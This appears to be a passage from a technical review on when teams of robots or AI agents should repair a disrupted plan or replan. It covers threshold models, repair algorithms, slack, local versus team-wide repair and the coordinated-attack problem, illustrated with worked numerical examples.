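In a plan of 20 actions where each depends on the one before, a failure affects 10.5 actions on average, including the one that failed. If the plan consists of four separate chains of five actions, a failure affects 3 actions on average. If all 20 actions are independent, a failure affects only the action that failed. A designer can therefore make a plan easier to repair by arranging the work in parallel.

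The calculation gives an upper limit on the damage. If B can't bring the last panel but A can, C's work on that panel doesn't have to change, even though it depended on B's trip. Tewari calls A's trip an effect-equivalent substitute. Teams often have such substitutes because several members can do the same job, so a team that only counted dependencies would replan too readily.

### The threshold for replanning

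Tewari then compares the payoffs of the three responses:

- **Repair:** *V* − *c*(*d*) − *q*(*d*) − *s* × *n* × *r*(*d*)
- **Replan:** *V* − *C* − *s* × *n* × *R*
- **Abandon:** *W*

The table explains the symbols, slightly simplified here, and gives values for an invented example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | Value of the best plan available after the disruption | 40 |
| *W* | Value of abandoning the goal, for instance by handing it to a human | 25 |
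| *n* | Number of actions left | 20 |
| *d* | Effective depth of the damage, from 0 to 1 | Varies |
| *c*(*d*) | Cost of working out the repair | 10*d* |
| *q*(*d*) | Loss of quality compared with the best fresh plan | 10*d* |
| *C* | Cost of working out a fresh plan | 6 |
| *r*(*d*) | Fraction of the plan that repair changes | 0.5*d* |
| *R* | Fraction of the plan that replanning changes | 0.7 |
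| *s* | Price of each changed action | 0, 0.5 or 1 |

Tewari calls *s* the *stability price*. It stands for the trouble that each change causes to the people and agents who relied on the old plan. Deeper damage makes repair more expensive, while the cost of replanning stays the same. There is therefore a single threshold, *d**, below which repair is better than replanning. Setting the two payoffs equal gives

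40 − 10*d** − 10*d** − 10*sd** = 40 − 6 − 14*s*

*d** = (6 + 14*s*) / (20 + 10*s*)

| Price of a changed action | Threshold *d** | Value of replanning | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 34 | Repair below 0.30 and replan above it |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 27 | Repair below 0.52 and replan above it |
| 1 | 0.67 | 20 | Repair below 0.50 and abandon above it |

In the last row, repair is better than replanning up to a depth of 0.67, but the team never replans because abandoning the goal is now worth more than replanning. Repair is worth more than abandoning only up to a depth of 0.50. At a price of 3.5 or more, repair is at least as good as replanning at every depth, although abandoning may be better than both.

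A penalty for changing actions can justify keeping a worse plan. At a depth of 0.40, repair loses 8 points in computation and quality, while replanning loses 6, so the team should replan if changes carry no penalty. But repair changes 4 actions and replanning changes 14, so repair is better overall if the penalty is more than 0.2 points per change.

The shape of the plan can also determine whether to repair or replace it. In the chain of 20 actions, with no penalty for changes, repair is better only if the failure is among the last five actions. With a penalty of 0.5, it is better if the failure is among the last ten. In the four parallel chains, a single failure can't affect more than five actions, a depth of 0.25, so repair is better wherever the failure occurs, even with no penalty.

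Larger plans tend to favor repair. Suppose the plan had 40 actions, and that repairing a given fraction of it and replanning each took twice as much effort, with the same loss of quality. With no penalty for changes, the threshold would rise from 0.30 to 0.40. Tewari proves that the threshold rises with plan size if the total cost of replanning grows at least as fast as the total cost of repair. This fits the 2006 finding that repair's advantage was greatest on large problems.

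#### When planning costs almost nothing

Language models can produce a new plan with little effort. If replanning took no effort in the example, the threshold would be 0 with no penalty for changes, 0.28 with a penalty of 0.5 and 0.47 with a penalty of 1. Without the penalty, an agent would make a new plan after every disturbance and have no reason to keep any of the old one.

Tewari therefore recommends that designers penalize agents for the changes they make. Otherwise each agent may keep improving its own plan and disrupting its teammates. The case for a penalty is slightly weaker if small repairs also take no effort and lose no quality, as may be true for a language model. An agent then has no reason to replace a slightly damaged plan, even without a penalty.

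Some changes carry a fixed overhead, such as a human review that takes the same time however much the plan has changed. This overhead is the same for repair and replanning, so it doesn't move the threshold between them. Overhead favors repair only if it rises with the number of changes.

### Repeated repairs

The example covers one disruption, but a long job may have many. Each repair has to fit around earlier ones, so the plan can become harder to work with. Tewari calls this accumulated burden *patch debt*.

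Suppose something breaks before every stage of a job and the team has to fix it each time. A repair takes 2 units of effort and a fresh plan takes 6, but each repair also adds 1 unit to every stage, including the current one, until the next fresh plan. A team that always replans spends 6 units per stage. The average falls to 4.5 with one repair between fresh plans and 4.33 with two, then rises to 4.5 with three, so the best policy is to repair twice and then replan. A team that compared only the immediate effort of 2 and 6 would keep repairing, and its effort per stage would keep rising.

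In Tewari's fuller model, disruptions arrive at random and the agent may also carry on without fixing them. The model has three main results:

- If every revision costs something, the agent should tolerate small problems. It may rightly keep following a plan that it wouldn't choose if it were starting now.
- The agent should revise once the mismatch between the plan and the world passes a threshold, provided that mismatch becomes costly at least as fast as repair does.
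- Repair eventually gives way to replanning if the cost of patch debt grows large enough to outweigh the extra cost of a fresh plan. If the debt levels off before then, endless repair can be best.

Tewari also solved the model numerically for randomly chosen settings. In 22 of 25 cases, more frequent disruptions made the agent tolerate more mismatch before revising, since a repair is worth less if something else will soon break. Tewari doesn't prove that this pattern holds in general.

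Repairs may not always add debt. A repair may simplify the plan as well as fix it, just as a programmer may simplify code while correcting an error. In that case, the number of repairs since the last fresh plan would be a poor guide to when to replan.

### When is it worth measuring the damage?

The threshold is useful only if the team has some idea how deep the damage goes. Finding out may take computation, or a robot may have to stop and inspect something. Tewari shows that this effort can be worthwhile only if the result could change the team's choice.

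In the earlier example with a price of 0.5, the threshold was 0.52. Suppose the depth is equally likely to be 0.32 or 0.72. Repair is worth 32 in the first case and 22 in the second, an average of 27. Replanning is worth 27 in both. A team that measures the damage can repair in the first case and replan in the second, for an average of 29.5. The team should measure the damage if doing so uses less than 2.5 points.

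If the depth is either 0.60 or 1.00, the team should replan in both cases, so measuring it has no value. If the depth is either 0.50 or 0.54, the uncertainty is much smaller, but measuring is worth 0.25 points because the two values lie on opposite sides of the threshold. A team whose disruptions are always severe can replan every time without measuring, as long as replanning is better than giving up.

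These figures assume that the measurement is always right. The tests of failure attribution described earlier suggest that language models often can't identify the step that caused a failure. An unreliable diagnosis is worth less than these figures imply, and the team may do better to choose a response without diagnosing the failure.

### What the price leaves out

Tewari's model has only one decision-maker. It represents other agents only through the stability price, which the designer has to supply. The model doesn't derive that price from what the other agents are doing or how they would respond. Tewari calls it an open question whether revisions that are best for each agent are also best for a group. If agent A's new plan leads agent B to replan, and B's new plan then interferes with A's, a fixed price per action could leave out most of the disruption.

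The model also applies the same penalty to every changed action, even though B's choice of route may matter to nobody and the delivery of the panel matters a great deal to C. A planner that treats promises as soft goals can penalize broken promises directly, and a team that knows who relies on what should prefer that approach.

Tewari tested the model's results on thousands of random numerical examples and found no violations. Those tests show that the mathematics is consistent, but only experiments can show whether real planners behave as the model assumes.

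### What counts as a repair?

Zaidins and colleagues compared three repair programs for *hierarchical* plans, in which a planner breaks each large task into smaller ones until it reaches individual actions. For example, it might break "deliver a panel" into loading the panel, driving it to the site and unloading it.

- **IPyHOPPER** simulates the rest of the plan. If an action would fail, it looks for another way to do the task that contains that action, then moves up to larger tasks if necessary.
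- **SHOPFixer** records which steps depend on which. It uses these links to find the first step that the disruption has spoiled, and rebuilds the affected part of the plan.
- **Rewrite** plans the whole job again, as if it had known about the disruption from the start. The new plan has to begin with exactly the actions that the agent has already taken, but the rest can be entirely different.

Suppose B drops a panel on the way to the site. IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer can treat the delivery as failed and start it again. Rewrite can repair the plan only if the designer provided a standard way of delivering a panel that begins with loading one, driving and then loading another. In the experiments, Rewrite found no repair for this reason when a satellite lost its calibration just before taking an image, while the other two programs calibrated it again.

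Zaidins and colleagues gave the programs identical plans and disruptions in three domains, with 50 runs of each problem and a limit of 300 seconds per run.

| Domain | SHOPFixer | IPyHOPPER | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, 20 problems | Solved every run | Solved every run | Solved 60 to 85 percent of runs |
| Rovers, 20 problems | Solved every run of 17 problems | Solved every run of 15 problems | Generally solved fewer runs than the others |
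| Openstacks, a manufacturing task, 30 problems | Solved every run | Solved every run of 21 problems | Solved every run |

IPyHOPPER was generally fastest on easier problems because it spent little time preparing. On harder ones, SHOPFixer's record of dependencies helped. In the last Rovers problem, SHOPFixer succeeded in every run and IPyHOPPER in only 36 percent. Rewrite was usually the slowest because it redid so much of the plan.

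The comparison is somewhat unfair to Rewrite. Its inventors had no working version to share, so Zaidins and colleagues wrote one themselves, whereas members of their own team had developed the other two programs. Rewrite's inventors had also cared more about a clear definition than about speed.

The results complicate Tewari's model, which assigns the same repair effort to all damage of a given depth. The same damage can be easy to repair with one program, hard with another and impossible with a third. A team therefore has to set its threshold for the program it uses. It should also check what the program preserves, since Rewrite keeps the agent's past actions but does nothing to keep its future ones.

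### Repairing travel plans

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repair with replanning by testing three methods on complete travel itineraries in which a flight, hotel or attraction had become unavailable. The first method used a language model to extract the traveler's requirements and a mathematical solver to build a new itinerary, without consulting the old one. The second, IPyHOPPER, used no language model. In the third, a language model edited the old itinerary by adding, replacing or deleting items.

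In 125 of the 500 cases with one disruption, the traveler's requirements had become impossible to meet, and the right answer was to say so. Another 200 cases had two or three disruptions at once, and all of them had a solution. The table gives the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model for replanning and editing. Only successful revisions count toward the figures for changes and for the share of the itinerary kept.

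| Measure | Replanning | IPyHOPPER | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One disruption:** success | 97.0% | 96.8% | 87.8% |
| Average number of changes | 6.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of the itinerary kept | 65% | 93% | 93% |
| **Several disruptions:** success | 93.0% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| Average number of changes | 9.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Share of the itinerary kept | 57% | 87% | 86% |
| Median time | 4.5 s | 2.3 s | 30.8 s |
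| Average tokens used | 1,594 | 0 | 67,631 |

No method was best on every measure. After one disruption, replanning and IPyHOPPER succeeded about equally often, so IPyHOPPER would be the better choice if avoiding changes mattered even slightly. After several disruptions, replanning succeeded more often but changed the plan about four times as much. Editing used by far the most tokens, which shows that finding a small change can take a lot of computation.

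The choice of language model also mattered. In cases with several disruptions, replanning solved only 85.5 percent with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 84.0 percent with Qwen 3.8 Flash, both lower than IPyHOPPER's rate. DeepSeek's results also show that finding a plan and recognizing that none exists are different skills. In single-disruption cases, replanning with DeepSeek solved more of the solvable cases than editing did, but it recognized only 85 of the 125 impossible ones, while editing recognized all of them.

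A rough calculation shows when repair is the better choice after several disruptions. Suppose a successful trip is worth 100 points and each change subtracts *s* points. Ignoring computation and differences in plan quality, replanning with Gemini is worth 0.93 × (100 − 9.1*s*) on average, and repairing with IPyHOPPER is worth 0.89 × (100 − 2.2*s*). Repair is better if *s* is above about 0.6. A traveler who would give up 1 percent of the trip's value to avoid each change should therefore prefer repair, despite its lower success rate.

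Tewari points out that these results fit the threshold model, since replanning did better only when there were several disruptions and the language model was strong. The support is limited because Tewari didn't fit the model to the data, and the number of disruptions only roughly indicates how far the damage spread. Yuan and colleagues also caution that the groups of cases used different itineraries and that the methods differed in more than how much of the plan they could change. The replanning method had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary, and might have changed less with one.

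IPyHOPPER fixed 359 of the 375 solvable single-disruption travel cases by changing just one item. This counts against one of Tewari's predictions, that replanning would become competitive after fairly modest damage. Tewari expected this because travel plans contain many dependencies. For example, a later flight can spoil a visit the same afternoon. In these cases the damage rarely had to spread, presumably because another flight or hotel could usually replace the lost one.

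The two leading methods also failed on mostly different cases. After several disruptions, IPyHOPPER solved 178 of the 200 cases and replanning with Gemini solved 186. Both solved 167 of the same cases, so at least one of them solved 197. An agent that tried repair first and replanned only if repair failed could have solved all 197, with an average of about 2.8 changes per case. Tewari's extended model allows for this kind of fallback.

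An agent that falls back on replanning has to recognize when a repair has failed and leave enough time to replan. IPyHOPPER's median time was only 2.3 seconds, but in 12 of the 200 cases it ran until its 300-second limit. A team with a deadline should set a much shorter time limit on repair before it replans.

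## How can a disruption be handled without involving the whole team?

If a panel is late but the plan has time to spare, robot C can wait, and the plan needs no repair. If robot B breaks down, the repair may not need every robot, since robot A may be able to take over B's trips while C carries on. Involving fewer robots means fewer messages and less disturbance to work that is going well, but those few robots may settle on a change that harms the rest of the plan.

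### Running late without a new plan

*Slack* is the amount by which an event can be late without breaking the plan. A planner can calculate it with a *temporal network*, a set of events with limits on the time between them. Each limit has the form

*t*₂ − *t*₁ ≤ *b*

which means that the second event can happen at most *b* minutes after the first.

Suppose C needs 10 minutes to fit a panel and will finish the third one at minute 43. B plans to deliver the fourth at minute 40 and can't arrive before minute 38. C has to finish by minute 60.

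| Event | Planned minute | Minutes when it can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| B delivers the fourth panel | 40 | 38 to 50 |
| C starts to fit it | 43 | 43 to 50 |
| C finishes | 53 | 53 to 60 |

If B arrives by minute 43, its delay affects nobody. If it arrives between minutes 43 and 50, C starts late but still finishes in time. The team needs a new plan only if B arrives after minute 50.

A shortest-path algorithm can find these ranges. According to Lund (2017), an event can then happen at any time in its range and the remaining events will still have workable times. But the ranges shrink as the robots use them up. If B arrives at minute 47, C has to start by minute 50, so only 3 minutes of slack remain, and B shouldn't treat the whole 10 minutes as its own.

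An *action dependency graph* records which actions have to wait for which others, without clock times. It suits fleets of robots that share narrow passages. Suppose the store has a doorway that opens straight onto a ramp, and each has room for one robot. B is coming in up the ramp and through the doorway, and A is going out by the same route. The plan lets B use both first. If B is late, A waits inside until B has passed, so they can't collide however long B takes.

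If B has stopped for ten minutes before reaching the ramp, A wastes time by waiting for it. The team could let A go first, but it would have to change the order at both the doorway and the ramp. If it changed the order only at the doorway, A could enter the doorway while B drove onto the ramp, and each would block the other. In the graph, this deadlock appears as a cycle of actions that each depend on the next, so a program can check for cycles before it approves a new order.

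Reordering actions is enough when robots only compete for a space or a tool, but it doesn't help when one action supplies what another needs. For example, a robot can't fit a panel that hasn't arrived.

A planner can also allow for delays in advance. In multi-robot path finding, which plans collision-free routes for a whole fleet, a plan tolerates *k* delays if no robots collide when each falls up to *k* steps behind. A planner can guarantee this by keeping every crossing empty for *k* steps after a robot is due to leave it. The robots can then absorb a short delay without signals, but they take longer even when none is delayed. With a dependency graph, A waits only until B has passed, but it has to be able to tell when that happens.

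### When is a new schedule worth sending?

Being early can also break a plan. *DREAM* (Abrahams, Chu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of two drones that must exchange images of a wildfire at a meeting point within 10 seconds. Drone A's flight takes 6 seconds on average. Drone B's takes 2, and B then needs 2 more to photograph the site. They can connect only if they are ready within 2 seconds of each other. If both leave at once, B will probably be ready too soon, so it should wait before setting off.

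A schedule made in advance can include this wait, but it can't respond if A arrives after 2 seconds instead of 6. An earlier algorithm, DREA, made a new schedule after every uncertain event, such as the end of a flight. This used a lot of computing time and many messages, so Abrahams and colleagues added two tests.

Let *α* be the chance that any one uncertain event happens outside the period the schedule allows for it, and let *n* be the number of uncertain events since the current schedule took effect. DREAM computes a new schedule when

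(1 − *α*)^*n* ≤ *r*

It then sends that schedule to the agents only if

|new *α* − old *α*| ≥ *c*

The designer chooses the thresholds *r* and *c*. With *r* at 0.5, DREAM first reschedules after seven uncertain events if *α* is 0.1, because 0.9^7 is about 0.48, and after two if *α* is 0.3. With *c* at 0.0625, DREAM keeps a new schedule on the planner's computer if it changes *α* from 0.10 to 0.12, but sends it to the agents if it changes *α* from 0.10 to 0.20.

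Abrahams and colleagues simulated 540 scheduling problems 100 times each and averaged the results over the 436 that at least one method could solve. The problems were hard, and even DREA succeeded in only 34 percent of runs. With the thresholds above, DREAM achieved 98 percent of DREA's success rate with 47 percent of its messages and 81 percent of its computing time. Sending too few schedules lowered the success rate. When DREAM rescheduled after every uncertain event but *c* was 0.25, it sent 35 percent as many schedules and achieved 88 percent of DREA's success rate.

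The right thresholds depend on the problem. On 73 larger planetary rover problems, a team that never rescheduled achieved just over 90 percent of DREA's success rate. Sending 3 to 5 percent as many schedules as DREA raised that to 97 to 99 percent.

A weakness of the test for sending is that it compares the new schedule's risk with the risk the old schedule had when DREAM made it, not the risk it has now. Suppose the old schedule began with an *α* of 0.1, and a late arrival has since made it almost certain to fail. If the new schedule also has an *α* of 0.1, DREAM won't send it, even though the agents need it.

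### Letting a teammate take over

Slack and new schedules don't help when a robot can't do its job at all. In STEAM, the teamwork rules for helicopter pilots, the constraints on roles reveal when the loss of one role has made a joint step unachievable. The team then looks for a substitute in four steps, which Tambe describes as follows:

1. **Find candidates.** Each pilot compares what the role requires with its own abilities and those of its teammates and subteams. Whoever caused the failure isn't eligible.
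2. **Rule out those with critical duties.** A pilot can't take over if the team already depends on its present role, for example because the step needs every role or because everyone else is following that pilot.
3. **Announce the substitution.** A pilot volunteers itself, or the leader of a subteam volunteers the subteam, and tells the team.
4. **Drop old duties.** The substitute gives up any less important duties that conflict with the new role.

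If B breaks down at the building site, both A and C may be able to carry panels. But C is the only robot that can assemble them, so the second step rules C out. A has delivered the frame and has no duties left, so it announces that it will fetch the remaining panels.

These steps solved the problem of the company that took off without a scout. The leader of a subteam that could scout volunteered it for the job, and its members dropped their old duties. When the company's only scout crashed and there was no suitable substitute, the company gave up and flew home instead of waiting indefinitely.

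STEAM treats repair as a joint step because the loss of a joint step affects the whole team. Every member commits to the repair and has the usual duty to inform teammates about it. Otherwise, one pilot might fly home while another was still arranging a substitute. STEAM also treats giving up as a joint step, for the same reason.

If a subteam's step fails, only that subteam repairs it, and its messages stay within the subteam. The rest of the team has to respond only if the subteam can no longer perform its role in the larger plan.

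The procedure relies on a designer to supply knowledge, such as which abilities a role requires, and on the agents noticing the failure. When Tambe moved STEAM to simulated soccer, the players often failed to recognize that a teammate had failed, for instance at making a pass, which limited the use of the repair rules. The four steps don't rank the candidates, so the substitute can do the job but may not be the best one.

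### Does repair need fewer messages?

Sometimes no single teammate can fill the gap, and several agents have to work out a change together. Nebel and Koehler proved that repairing a plan can take as much computation as making a new one. But communication may be scarcer than computation. Underwater robots, for example, can carry powerful computers but communicate mostly by sound, which is slow and resource-intensive.

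*Decentralized Multi-agent Plan Repair in Dynamic Environments* (Komenda, Novák and Pěchouček, 2012) proposes that repairing a plan should take fewer messages than replanning when agents' tasks depend heavily on one another. It distinguishes *public* actions, which involve facts that another agent's actions also involve, from *private* ones, which don't. B's delivery of a panel is public because C needs the panel, but B's choice of route may be private.

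In this planning method, the agents first exchange messages to agree on a sequence of public actions. Each agent then fills in its own private actions without consulting the others. A problem is tightly coordinated if every plan that solves it without unnecessary steps uses public actions often. Replanning such a problem requires the agents to reach many agreements again, while repairing the existing plan can keep most of the old ones.

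Komenda and colleagues designed three ways to repair a plan:

- **Back on track:** The team plans a route from the present state to any state that the old plan would have passed through, then follows the old plan from there.
- **Simple lazy repair:** The agents carry out whatever remains of the old plan and skip any actions that have become impossible. They add a new plan at the end to reach the goal.
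- **Repeated lazy repair:** This works in the same way, but if something else goes wrong before the agents reach the added part, they discard that part and make another one for the end.

Suppose B drops the third panel on the way. To get back on track, B picks up the panel and delivers it, and the team continues as planned. Under lazy repair, B goes on to fetch the fourth panel, C fits what it can, and the team deals with the missing panel at the end. If fitting the fourth panel closed off the space for the third, lazy repair would lead to a dead end, where no later plan could finish the building.

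The researchers tested the first and third methods against replanning in simulations with different degrees of coordination. The disturbance was usually that one agent's action didn't happen.

| Task | How tightly the agents' work interlocks | Messages compared with replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks and planes moving packages | Tightly, since they wait for each other to load and unload | 59% for back on track, 43% for repeated lazy repair |
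| The same, with random changes to the world | Tightly | No advantage for repair |
| Rovers exploring | Loosely, since they share only a radio channel at the end | About the same |
| Satellites taking images | Not at all | More for repair |

The first row supports the hypothesis, and the last two show its limits. Repair saves most when the agents depend on each other most, because those agents have the most agreements to preserve, even though a failure can also spread furthest among them. The second row shows that the kind of disturbance matters too. If an action fails to happen, the team is still near a state that the old plan expected, whereas a random change may leave it far from any such state.

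The plans in these tests were simple, with at most two points of coordination, because the planning program couldn't handle more. The program also had to search for each possible state separately when using the back-on-track method, which probably made the method look worse than it is. Although both methods reduced the number of messages, all the agents still took part in the planning.

### One robot tries first

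A robot can often fix a problem by itself if it knows why the plan includes an action. In *Intra-Robot Replanning and Learning for Multi-Robot Teams in Complex Dynamic Domains* (Cooksey, 2019), a central planner attaches to each action the reasons for choosing it. The robot checks whether those reasons still hold. If one doesn't, the robot tries a ready-made remedy and can call the central planner if necessary.

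In one simulation, two underwater vehicles zigzagged across the boundary between fresh and salt water. They had to meet at the surface after each crossing, but currents carried them off course. The meeting place mattered only because the vehicles had to be within radio range of each other, so a vehicle that surfaced in the wrong place but near its partner didn't need to repair its plan. If it couldn't connect, it could go to the agreed location and try again, which was usually much faster than a 10-minute satellite call to the planner.

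Trying a local remedy first was sometimes worse. When large waves blocked the radio, the vehicles waited five minutes for a connection and then had to call the satellite anyway. The best policy in those conditions was to go to the agreed location and call immediately. In strong, variable currents, searching for the partner in a star-shaped pattern took longer than relying on the satellite. A robot therefore needs some idea of when a local remedy is likely to work.

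Cooksey's soccer robots benefited from involving one more player. A robot with the ball had to pass to a teammate while two opponents tried to stop the pass. The table shows how often it succeeded in 500 simulated trials of each method.

| What the robot with the ball does | Successful passes |
|---|---|
| Passes as planned | 2.4% |
| Dribbles around the nearer opponent before passing | 31.0% |
| Also waits until the pass has at least a 15 percent estimated chance of success | 37.0% |
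| Also moves the area where its teammate waits | 60.6% |

Dribbling made the biggest difference, and changing the teammate's position came next, because the second opponent was marking the teammate. But when the players started in random positions, the last two methods did about equally well, with success rates of 47.7 and 46.7 percent. Involving a teammate helps when only the teammate can avoid the obstacle.

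*Dittany* (2026) applies a similar order to software built from several agents. It first tries to correct a defect within the current action. If the defect comes from a missing result or requires changes to unfinished tasks, it repairs the wider graph of tasks. When no eligible repairs remain, it reports what is unresolved rather than repeating a failed repair.

### Widening the circle

A robot that can't solve a problem alone has to decide whom to ask for help. *CASCADE* (Bi, 2026) describes a method for factories and supply chains that starts with a few agents and adds more only when those agents can't find an acceptable solution.

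Suppose C needs someone to bring the last panel. It ranks the other agents by their ability to help, how close they are in the communication network and how similar their roles or past relationships are to its own. It sends a request to the best few nearby. They reply with offers, and C builds a tentative plan from those offers. It then applies two tests:

- **Feasibility:** The plan must meet C's need despite the disruption.
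- **Stability:** The plan must stay within set limits on risk and on how much it changes.

If the plan passes both checks, C confirms the offer. If it fails either one, C sends the request to a larger group. Offers remain tentative until C confirms them, so a failed attempt doesn't commit anyone. An agent that accepts may need something itself. For example, if A has to recharge before it can fetch the panel, A sends the next requests. The process stops when it has met every need or reached its limit on messages or time.

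The stability test can lead C to reject a workable repair because it changes too much. C then asks more agents, because a larger group can sometimes find a repair that changes less.

Bi tested the method on a simulated factory with 20 machines and 6 mobile robots. CASCADE replanned much faster than a central planner and used fewer messages, though there were only five trials. Bi also removed active suppliers, one at a time, from a supply chain for car cockpits. In 73 of the 84 cases, both methods found a feasible plan. Repairs spread further when the removed supplier had many connections or few substitutes. This pattern is plausible, but the evidence is uncertain because the analysis was supposed to cover only those 73 cases, and its four groups add up to 84.

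Checking risk was clearly useful in a separate test, where a supplier's delivery time doubled. Agents that planned for bad outcomes spent 1.4 percent more than those that planned for the average, but their total lateness was 3 time units instead of 8. When the delivery time increased by only 20 percent, planning for bad outcomes had no benefit.

The experiments don't show that CASCADE worked because it involved more agents step by step. Bi acknowledges that they lack two important comparisons, one with a group of fixed size and one with a group that grows on a schedule without any tests. The message counts for the supply chain may also favor CASCADE. They include a request and a reply between a central planner and every agent after each disruption, though a real planner might already have much of that information.

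### Subteams and rolling plans

In a warehouse or a rescue operation, new tasks keep arriving, so a complete plan soon goes out of date. A *rolling-window* planner plans only the near future and extends the plan as the robots work. *HULK* (Luo, Li and Guo, 2026) combines this approach with dividing the fleet into subteams.

HULK's upper layer assigns the next few tasks, such as searching an area, to subteams. Within an area, each subteam decides for itself which robot does what, and it adjusts as it discovers more work. For example, a subteam that finds an extra victim can assign robots to the rescue without a new plan for the fleet. HULK reassigns tasks across the fleet only under one of three conditions:

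- The subteams have finished more than half of the tasks assigned to them.
- Someone has given the fleet a new mission.
- A subteam can't find any workable way to do its task.

Only the third condition involves more of the team after a failure. Even then, HULK doesn't interrupt tasks already under way, so subteams that are making progress can continue.

Subteams can absorb losses only while the fleet has spare capacity. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with 120 robots and 50 tasks, the fleet completed every mission, whether the robots' failure probability was 5 or 10 percent. With 150 robots and 80 tasks, the success rate was 100 percent at the lower failure probability and 97 percent at the higher one. They attribute the drop to a shortage of remaining robots with the right abilities.

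### Can local fixes make the whole plan worse?

All these methods stop once they find a change that is good enough for the agents involved, so they may miss a better one that involves other agents. Suppose A can fetch the last panel in 5 minutes, but this delays a frame that A was due to take to a second building site, where two robots will then wait 10 minutes each. Robot D, which is idle at that site, could fetch the panel in 12 minutes. Sending A takes up 5 + 20 = 25 robot-minutes, compared with 12 for D. If either robot would arrive in time for C, it is worth spending up to 13 robot-minutes to find out about D.

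CASCADE might miss the delay to the frame, because its stability test measures change and risk only for the agent that made the request. That agent is C, which gets its panel on time either way. A could list the delay as a drawback in its offer, but if C has no other offer, it has nothing to compare that drawback with.

In the package-delivery tests by Komenda and colleagues, repairing the plan took fewer steps on average than replanning: 96 percent as many with the back-on-track method and 81 percent as many with repeated lazy repair. But in the worst cases, both repair methods took about 30 percent more steps than replanning. A team with a tight deadline may care more about the worst cases than about the average.

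HULK's results give a better idea of how much a wider plan could help. Luo and colleagues compared it with other methods on a fleet of 80 robots with 30 tasks containing 492 subtasks. Response time is the time from a mission's release to its completion.

| Method | Response time | Average planning time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HULK, planning six tasks ahead | 62.7 s | 1.4 s | 100% |
| HULK, planning all known tasks | 77.5 s | Over 15 min | 100% |
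| HULK, one task per subteam | 112.1 s | 0.3 s | 100% |
| One optimization of all robots and tasks | 88.5 s | 100 s | 100% |
| One optimization of all robots and subtasks | 28.3 s | 19 s | 86% |

Optimizing every subtask for the whole fleet more than halved the response time, so leaving subtasks to subteams slows the response. But full optimization failed in 14 percent of runs, which Luo and colleagues attribute to ignoring uncertainty about the subtasks. The response times also seem to leave out planning time, since one method had a response time of 77.5 seconds but took over 15 minutes to plan. If each mission had to wait for two rounds of planning, HULK and full optimization would both take about 66 seconds.

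The table also shows that planning for more of the team or further ahead isn't always better. HULK did worse when it planned all known tasks than when it planned six, and worse still when it gave each subteam only one. Planning a moderate number of tasks let it respond to new information while still accounting for what came next.

Regular replanning can also limit the harm from a poor local fix. In one run of HULK, the fleet reassigned its tasks 12 times in 154 seconds. A subteam's poor choice could still spoil its current task, but the fleet could soon assign the next tasks differently. At the building site, A might fetch the last panel because nobody asked D, but D could still be sent with the frame after a review of both sites a few minutes later.

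## How can all members change to a new plan together?

A new plan helps only if no robot keeps following the old one. When robot B radios A to ask it to take over the fourth panel, the message may get lost. B could ask A to confirm, but then A can't tell whether its confirmation arrived. Adding more confirmations doesn't solve this, because whichever robot sends the last one can't tell whether it arrived.

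### The coordinated attack problem

In 1978, the database researcher Jim Gray described the difficulty with a story about two generals, North and South. Their divisions are camped on two hills above an enemy in the valley. They will win if they attack at the same moment, but a division that attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may be captured on the way.

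North sends a message proposing to attack at dawn. North won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so South sends a confirmation. But South knows that North won't attack without this confirmation, so South won't attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived. North then has to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give a short proof that no number of messages is enough:

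1. If no message arrives, South knows nothing of the attack, so the generals can't attack together.
2. Suppose that *k* delivered messages aren't enough but *k* + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message then attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
3. The generals never attack separately, so the receiver must attack even if the last message gets lost.
4. The last message therefore made no difference, and *k* messages were enough after all. This contradicts step 2.

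The generals can't attack even on a night when every messenger gets through, because a guaranteed joint attack requires *common knowledge*. Common knowledge has the same infinite levels as mutual belief, but with knowledge of a true fact in place of belief, and each delivered message adds only one level. Halpern and Moses prove that when messages can get lost, nothing becomes common knowledge that wouldn't have become so without any messages.

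### What remains possible

The proof shows that no procedure can guarantee a simultaneous switch over an unreliable channel. Halpern and Moses show that the generals can't even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually attack. But if messages usually arrive, the generals can make it very likely that both attack.

Eventual agreement becomes possible if every message is sure to arrive. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) describes two generals who want to attack at sundown and need an hour to prepare. Around noon, one general learns that conditions are good and sends an emissary, who always arrives but takes between one and two hours. The first general can start preparing when the emissary leaves, and the second can start when the emissary arrives. They don't have common knowledge in the usual sense before sundown, because neither knows exactly when the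 other learned what. The paper proposes a definition of common knowledge that fits such cases. It concerns what one general knows when sending the message and what the other knows when receiving it, so the two moments needn't coincide.

Clocks help when the members must all switch at the same moment. If messages take at most 5 seconds and the robots' clocks differ by at most 2 seconds, B can name a switching time at least 7 seconds ahead. As long as no message is lost, every robot will have the message by then, and they will all switch within 2 seconds of each other.

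Robots can agree in advance on a change of plan that takes effect without a message. For example, they could decide at the start that A will fetch the fourth panel unless B reports by minute 35 that it has picked the panel up. The two generals proof assumes that the generals do nothing if no message arrives, whereas here A starts the new plan if it hears nothing. A lost message can still cause a mistake. If B picks up the panel but its report doesn't get through, A makes a needless trip, which does less harm than a missing panel.

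### Repeating the message

Suppose the robots have no such agreement, and B can't make the fourth trip whatever the others do. B sends two separate messages, one telling A to fetch the panel and one telling C to expect A. Each message has an independent 10 percent chance of getting lost. B sends both messages in each attempt, which takes 30 seconds, including time for replies.

After *n* attempts, the chance that A has missed every message is 0.1^*n*, and the same is true of C. If B switches regardless, the chance that at least one robot is still on the old plan is

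1 − (1 − 0.1^*n*)²

B might instead switch only after both A and C have confirmed, while A and C switch as soon as they hear. A message and its confirmation both get through with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. All three robots then switch with probability (1 − 0.19^*n*)², all three stay on the old plan with probability 0.1^(2*n*), and otherwise they are on different plans.

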